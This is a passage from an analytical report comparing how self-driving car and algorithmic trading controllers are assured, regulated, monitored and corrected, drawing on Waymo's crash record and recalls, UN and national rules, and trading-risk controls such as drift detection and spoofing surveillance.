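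The University of York's Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021) is narrower. It covers the learned component in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and its evidence, which makes it easier to find where an unsupported assumption entered. However, a good AMLAS argument for a pedestrian detector doesn't show that the whole car is safe.

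None of these documents sets an acceptable crash rate. Two companies could follow all four and release cars with very different levels of risk.

Waymo has published an outline of how it decides whether to approve a release. Its 2020 paper on safety readiness grouped the evidence into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. Its more recent account describes combining several quantitative evaluations with expert judgment and a system of safety governance, but gives no thresholds and doesn't explain what happens when the experts disagree with the quantitative results. The collision-avoidance standard that Kusano and colleagues describe is more specific, but without its detailed scores, outsiders can't check whether a particular release deserved approval.

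### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives from camera images, comments on its driving and follows written instructions. Instructions create hazards that other driving controllers don't have, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

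Yu and colleagues listed five functions that SimLingo has to perform, such as reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They also listed nine ordinary situations, such as changing lanes or reversing, and worked out what could happen in each if a function failed. They rated the resulting hazards by severity, likelihood and how easily someone could control them. Standard hazard analysis ends with these ratings, but a car that refuses every instruction would pass it easily. They therefore added "safe events," which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. From this extended analysis they wrote two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

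The safety case's top-level claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Real pedestrians don't behave randomly, so the case can't support a release on public roads. The case also relies partly on the simulator's scoring, as one reason the researchers give for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points.

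Yu and colleagues leave several topics out of the safety case for later work, including ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty. The paper doesn't measure how often these cause SimLingo to fail. Ambiguous instructions seem to me the most serious omission, since a passenger who says "go" at a yellow light may mean several things.

### Arguing backwards from the decision

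A common criticism of safety cases is that companies write them to justify a decision they have already made. The best-known example involves Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued more generally that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them.

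Learned controllers give companies many measures to choose from. Suppose a company measures its car in 20 independent ways, and an inadequate car has a 5 percent chance of passing each one by luck. Such a car has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. If the company decides afterwards which measures matter, it is doing much the same thing as a trading firm that reports only its best backtest.

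Defenders reply that independent reviewers can catch this, but that depends on what the reviewers see and whether anyone has to listen to them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers banks' models, describes "effective challenge" as requiring reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. An assessor who can comment on a safety case but can't delay the release meets only some of these requirements.

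It also helps to state the defeaters before the results come in. If the company commits to suspending night service after two failures in 10,000 encounters, it can't easily explain the failures away later. The company still chooses the threshold, so the reviewer should ask how likely an unsafe car is to trigger it.

A safety case also has to change with the system. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about generative AI, argue that traditional safety cases relied on stable designs and predictable components. With modern AI, they say, developers discover some of a system's abilities only after training, and a supplier may change the model without the operator's control. This is less of a concern for a driving controller, because its job is narrower and the company can freeze each version, but retraining can still invalidate old evidence. Lee and colleagues propose linking the safety case to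 each new test or software version, having an outside body validate it, and keeping approved versions in a registry. This would make changes easier to trace, but there is no evidence yet on whether it prevents accidents.

### Who must approve a driverless car

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles beforehand, but it can require a recall later. The standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and lights. In May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary.

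NHTSA wants to write such a rule. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. The agency had not yet asked for public comments. The law firm Sidley had earlier described the project, as listed on the government's spring 2025 agenda, as at the pre-rule stage.

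NHTSA is removing equipment rules that assume a human driver. One proposal, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), would drop the gear display requirement for cars without manual controls, and another would change the brake standard. The agency has also withdrawn a plan for more oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under that plan, set out in NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, companies could have volunteered for public reporting and independent assessment of their safety processes. The House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. A House bill introduced in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case.

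Much of the control over release therefore comes from state permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides. An applicant for deployment has to state the car's operating domain and certify that the car can follow traffic law within it. The department can later narrow or suspend the permit, as it has done with both Cruise and Waymo. It updated these rules in April 2026. Its 2025 proposal would have opened the permits to heavy trucks and added penalties short of suspension, such as limits on fleet size or location. A separate state law lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

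The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national approval system for self-driving vehicles. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles under the Act must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. An approved company, rather than the person in the car, is responsible for how the car drives. The Act was only partly in operation at the end of 2026. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before that.

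The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which means that an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and report data from cars in use. Authorities assess how manufacturers handle relevant traffic scenarios and whether their virtual tests are valid. The regulation initially covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

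UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the UN's June 2026 rules as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. Manufacturers would have to submit a safety case and show that their driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios and review simulation, track and road tests.

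There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. The matching Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It is a template that binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. Regulation No. 185 was not in force at the end of 2026. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gave the 1958 agreement's members six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The Korea Herald quoted an official who expected it to take effect in January 2027.

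The forum's working group chose this approach deliberately. According to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. That lets authorities consider situations no fixed test includes, but it leaves a lot to their judgment. For example, the rules don't define "competent and careful" numerically. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a UK proposal for guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the phrase. Some might compare the car with a reference driver, as Waymo does, while others might judge its behaviour directly, so the same car could pass under one method and fail under the other.

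NHTSA's planned tests would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Manufacturers would know what was required of them, but they could also tune a controller to the published tests. China appears to be combining the two approaches. Qianlong's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that the country had drafted a mandatory national standard, then awaiting approval. The draft covers the core of the UN rules and adds standard test scenarios and separate requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. China was also running pilot schemes for approving such cars and allowing them on roads.

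### Who must approve a trading controller

Firms in the United States and the EU do not need a financial regulator's approval before they use an execution algorithm. They approve it themselves, under rules that govern the approval process.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have checks that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken. The broker must keep these checks under its direct control, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify every year that they meet the rule. The rule applies whether a network or a person chose the order. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, also requires the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register and pass an exam.

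European rules cover more of the development process. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms to have effective risk controls, test their systems and tell their regulator that they use algorithmic trading. The regulator can ask for a description of a firm's strategies and limits. Under RTS 6, the technical standard that sets out the detailed requirements, a firm must test an algorithm before release and after any substantial update, and a person designated by senior management must sign it off. The firm must then launch the algorithm with preset limits on such things as order value, positions and venues. Each year it must validate its algorithms and controls, including a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

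Under RTS 6, tests should also ensure that an algorithm doesn't act in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. But the standard doesn't define a measure for any of these, so a firm with a weak simulator could easily conclude that its algorithm passes. Having controls also doesn't guarantee that they work. The UK kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU, and Citigroup's London desk was operating under it when the desk's price check let most of the mistaken orders through.

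Banks also have guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the best-known US document, SR 11-7 from 2011, with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under SR 26-2, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents that, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators can instead compare the model with others, which suits neural networks. The guidance isn't enforceable, and ignoring it won't in itself bring criticism from supervisors, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result.

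It is not entirely clear whether SR 26-2 covers a learned execution controller. The guidance covers AI models in general, but a footnote excludes generative and "agentic" AI without defining "agentic". A controller that places orders without human approval could arguably count as agentic. The guidance also defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. An order isn't an estimate, though the critic network used in training does produce estimates. The definition leaves out purely rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, which probably would have included much of the code in Knight's order router. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, which might settle some of these questions.

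In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. These banks must keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have them independently validated. A separate 2018 statement covers banks' algorithmic trading. None of this model-risk guidance, British or American, covers a trading firm that isn't part of a bank.

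The EU AI Act adds few requirements for trading algorithms. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading, so MiFID II remains the main law for a learned execution controller. The Act also leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle law.

### What each could borrow

Trading rules focus on controls around the algorithm because regulators can specify an order limit without knowing how the algorithm works. Driving regulators can't rely on limits as much because a car's fallback can cause harm, and those outside the United States increasingly want evidence about how the car behaves.

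Regulators could require trading firms to make testable claims about their controllers, as self-driving safety cases do. For example, a firm might have to argue that its controller doesn't profit from orders it cancels, within stated ranges of volatility and order size. The evidence could include a forced-deviation test like Tran and Yu's. This would fill a gap, because order limits provide no evidence about manipulation or collusion. The firm could show the case to its regulator in confidence, since publishing it would help rivals predict its orders. But traders adapt, so a true claim may become false within months. A full safety case for every small algorithm would also cost more than it was worth, so the requirement should probably apply only to controllers that trade enough to affect others.

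Driving regulators could borrow the controlled start in RTS 6 by approving each major software version only if it begins with a capped number of cars, places and hours. They could also require a named executive to certify each year that the limits on the car still work. RTS 6's annual stress test would be useful too, especially for remote assistance, though twice the previous peak may be too low a load to represent an emergency like the San Francisco power cut.

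## Monitoring a controller in service and correcting it

The operator of a controller in service can compare its performance with the claims that justified its release, and repair faults that testing missed. For self-driving cars, crash reports, recall filings and regulators' orders provide a large public record of both activities. Trading firms publish almost nothing comparable. Their monitoring methods are well known, but public evidence of how those methods fail comes mostly from enforcement cases.

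### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest public record. On its safety website, it compares its crashes over rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the car, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figures come from police records and state estimates of miles driven.

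Waymo's crash reports and the police records of human crashes don't cover the same kinds of crashes. Waymo has to report any contact that damages property, while many people never tell the police about a dent. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that both sources record fairly well, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. It limits the human figures to passenger vehicles on surface streets (not freeways) and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also leaves crashes out of its own count if nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either.

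NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. To correct for this, Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it from 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent with it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

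The table covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The serious-injury figure is the most striking, but it rests on the fewest events. For the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94 percent fewer such crashes, a reduction of 47, which means about 3 crashes against about 50 expected at the human rate. If these crashes happen independently, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 (a 95 percent Poisson interval). Dividing by 50 gives 1 to 18 percent of the human rate, so the true reduction is probably between 82 and 99 percent.

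The June update implies that Waymo recorded no further serious-injury crashes in another 50.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about eight. That count could change because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

Results for single cities need even more care. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. Cars that crashed at the same rate as human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

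### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's staff chose the method and did the analysis, but other researchers can check much of it because Waymo lists the crash reports it used and has published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The comparison doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. It also provides little evidence about deaths, which it combines with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over this distance, which only just approaches the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record with no deaths.

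The benchmark also uses annual traffic figures, so it can't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do more late-night driving than other cars, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

Some critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026), consider the human average far too low a bar. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Waymo says this is why it compares its cars with everyone on the road. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars, but does not show whether they drive as well as a careful person.

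The best outside support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study used 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). A car can do little about the driver behind it, and this result fits Waymo's own figures, in which front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

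The IIHS study covered far fewer miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) puts the total at 50 million and reports 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90 percent for injury crashes. The studies count different crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute to the gap.

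The IIHS study independently analysed data that came from Waymo. The study also criticised the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles, which matters more for companies that volunteer less data than Waymo does.

### Tesla and the missing mileage

Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all claim to be safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Checking such a claim requires data on both crashes and miles driven. The newspaper found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

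Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it runs. NHTSA estimates about 1,000, including Model Ys and Cybercabs, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026), which relies on the news site Electrek. Some of these cars carry human safety monitors, so a crash count for the whole fleet would mix supervised and unsupervised driving. Nobody outside the company can use this evidence to compare Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's.

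NHTSA has several Tesla cases on different matters. In September 2026 it began examining how Tesla decided that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, complies with federal equipment standards. This examination won't show how well the car drives. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened the case within hours of the first paid rides and gave Tesla until 30 October to respond.

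On 9 October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition cites three videos from social media, and NHTSA counts four incidents, none of them a crash. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. It also opened an investigation in October 2025 into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature runs red lights and drives in the wrong lane. The consumer version of that feature requires a person to supervise it, so its record can't substitute for a robotaxi's.

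### School buses: a repair in doubt

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

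Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The existing feature for giving way to buses had not caused this fault until it received the new predictions.

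Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year. According to School Bus Fleet, the district said five of them came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but violations continued after every car had it. One, on 12 January 2026, followed a remote agent's wrong answer. The NTSB lists another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

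On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy worked. NHTSA explained that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

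Neither side's figure is enough to tell whether the repair worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the repair lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped. Waymo's reply relies on citations, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act on it. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault produced none. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, when there are fewer chances for a violation. The reply is good news if footage from the buses' cameras and Waymo's own logs support it, and NHTSA can check both.

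### Freeway construction zones: a repair that failed

The fault on freeways recurred more clearly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists 13 cars entering closed construction zones. In Phoenix, one did so on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, after driving past signs that the ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

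Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. This leaves open how many cars made each mistake, and the repairs differ. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it and drives in anyway needs its priorities corrected, much like the cars that left a school bus to get out of its way.

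Waymo stopped freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. In September it extended freeway service to Austin.

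In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." According to CBS News, the department noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions.

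Waymo then also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other US markets. It said none of the Route 101 encounters had involved a collision or an injury, and that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. In late November the California restriction was still in force, with no end date. The department will review it once Waymo has evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Service on surface streets continues.

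### A good average and a bad fault

Waymo's crash record is compatible with these two failures because Waymo reported no collision from the school-bus fault or the November incursions on Route 101. The freeway incidents also fall outside a comparison limited to surface streets.

The 13 cars in the recall and the three near Burlingame make 16 known entries into construction zones. Even if some of these had caused serious injuries, the average would hardly have changed. If one entry in 50 seriously injured a worker (an invented rate), the expected harm from all 16 would be about 0.3 serious injuries. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars avoided 55 serious-injury crashes. Those 55 matter far more than the 16 entries in judging whether robotaxis have made these cities safer.

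A road worker has reason to judge differently. An average over 271 million miles covers risks to everyone on the street, but this fault concentrates its risk on the few people standing in a lane they have been told is closed. That risk grows as the cars drive more on freeways, and a fault shared by the whole fleet repeats until someone corrects it. Human drivers also pass school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on a recall, but a software update can't correct every human driver at once. A regulator can reasonably accept the overall record and still bar the cars from one kind of road.

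NHTSA applied a similar distinction after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from a low crash rate.

### Evidence that a repair works

Engineers can begin by replaying the recorded failures. The old software should fail in the replay, which shows that the replay captures the problem, and the new software should pass. They then need to test variations of those failures, because a repair can be too specific to the recorded cases. After the failures in Phoenix, Waymo worked on how its cars respond to freeway closures, but a month later its cars in the Bay Area entered closed freeway sections by driving between cones.

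Evidence from the road should count encounters as well as failures. Suppose a fleet commits 12 violations in 6,000 encounters with stopped school buses before a repair, and 20 in 40,000 afterwards. Most of the violations come after the repair, but the rate has fallen from one in 500 to one in 2,000, so the repair has helped a good deal without solving the problem. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Publishing that missing number would do more to resolve the dispute than any count of citations.

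Showing that a fault has become very rare takes longer. By the rule used for test miles, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would support a rate below one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. A fleet that met 500 stopped buses each school day would need 60 school days, or about three months of term. Further updates during that time would weaken the evidence.

The count should include every violation, whatever its cause. A car that waits correctly for a school bus until a remote agent tells it to proceed has a different fault from one that misjudges the bus, but the children face the same danger. The count should also come from a source other than the controller. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its log may omit the encounter, but a camera on the bus will still record the car going past.

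Finally, the repair must not cause a new fault. For example, a car that never passes a yellow bus would obey this law, but it would also stop behind parked buses and block the road.

### Measuring a trading controller's costs

For an execution controller, the nearest thing to a crash rate is transaction cost analysis. The firm compares what each order cost with what an order of that kind should cost. A common rule of thumb is

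expected cost = half the spread + c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

where the firm estimates c from past trades, often finding a value near 1. Suppose half the spread is 2 basis points, daily volatility is 200 and the order is 1 percent of the day's volume. With c equal to 1, the expected cost is 2 + 200 × 0.1, or 22 basis points. If the order actually costs 30, its excess cost is 8.

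This adjustment serves the same purpose as weighting a crash benchmark by neighbourhood. Without it, a controller would seem to be failing if its desk started receiving larger orders. But the formula is based on past markets, so the excess will also rise if trading has become more expensive for everybody. To tell whether the market or the controller is responsible, a firm can keep sending a small, random share of orders to a simple hand-written program. If costs rise for both the program and the learned controller, the market has probably changed, but if they rise only for the controller, the firm should examine it first.

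### Detecting drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a controller is in use. Firms can look for it in the controller's inputs before it affects costs. One standard measure, the population stability index, sorts an input into ranges and compares the share of live observations in each range with the share in training:

index = sum of (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

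Suppose spreads in the training data were narrow 60 percent of the time, medium 30 percent and wide 10 percent, and the live shares are 40, 35 and 25 percent. The index is 0.081 + 0.008 + 0.137, or about 0.23. By convention rather than theory, anything above 0.1 deserves attention and anything above 0.25 counts as a large shift. The index doesn't measure how a shift affects the controller, which may handle wide spreads well or may fail after a small change in an input it depends on heavily.

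Costs are more relevant but noisier. Checking each day separately would miss a small, lasting rise, so firms can keep a running total instead:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's average excess cost − 1

with the total reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. Subtracting 1 basis point a day stops ordinary noise from building up. Suppose the desk handles 200 orders a day, the cost of one order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches about 18. A permanent rise of 2 basis points would set it off after about 16 trading days on average. If nothing had changed, a false alarm would come about once every 175 trading days. A lower threshold would catch the rise sooner and produce more false alarms. Real performance would be worse than these figures, because orders on the same day share the same price movements.

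An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to move orders to the simple program, before deciding whether to retrain. If the cause is a broken data feed, retraining would teach the controller to trade on bad data.

### Surveillance for manipulation

Low trading costs can also be a warning, because a controller that has learned to spoof may trade unusually well and look like a success in cost analysis. Firms therefore need separate surveillance for spoofing, and EU rules require firms that use algorithmic trading to have an automated system for it. A typical check flags large orders on one side of the book that the controller cancels soon after trading on the other side.

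False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a firm produces a million order sequences a day, of which ten are manipulative, and its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Staff would get about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1 percent of them real. Citigroup staff did not act on hundreds of alerts in 2022, which suggests that people who get this many tend to leave some unaddressed.

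Investigators can search a human trader's messages for signs of an intention to cancel orders. A learned controller leaves no such messages, but the firm can run experiments on it. The firm could put the same version into a simulated market and hide its resting orders from the simulated traders. If the controller's later trades stop being profitable, the orders were probably making money by misleading others. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated traders were, so it would be supporting evidence rather than proof.

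### Controlling changes

To monitor a controller, a firm needs to know which version is running. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that relies heavily on computer models. According to the SEC, employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in how the firm protected some of its models could hurt clients, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and paid $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

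These models helped to choose investments rather than execute trades. The weakness would be just as serious in an execution controller, because altering a few numbers can change what a network does while the program around it looks the same. Watching returns is a slow way to catch such a change, particularly if it helps some accounts and hurts others. A firm can catch it much faster with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Before trading starts, each server calculates the hash of its network and settings, and does not trade if the result differs from the approved one. The same check would have found the server that Knight's technician missed.

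The people who can change a model should not be the ones who approve the change. Separate approval would not have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from an authorised release. To catch that kind of error, developers need to rerun tests of behaviour that the change was not meant to affect, especially after retraining. A firm that retrains every week, as Nasdaq does with its holding-period controller, can't hold a full review each time. It can instead approve the retraining procedure and require a review whenever the new version acts very differently from the old one in a fixed set of situations.

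Firms should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails, and practise going back to it. When Knight's staff tried to undo their update during the crisis, they spread the fault from one server to all eight.
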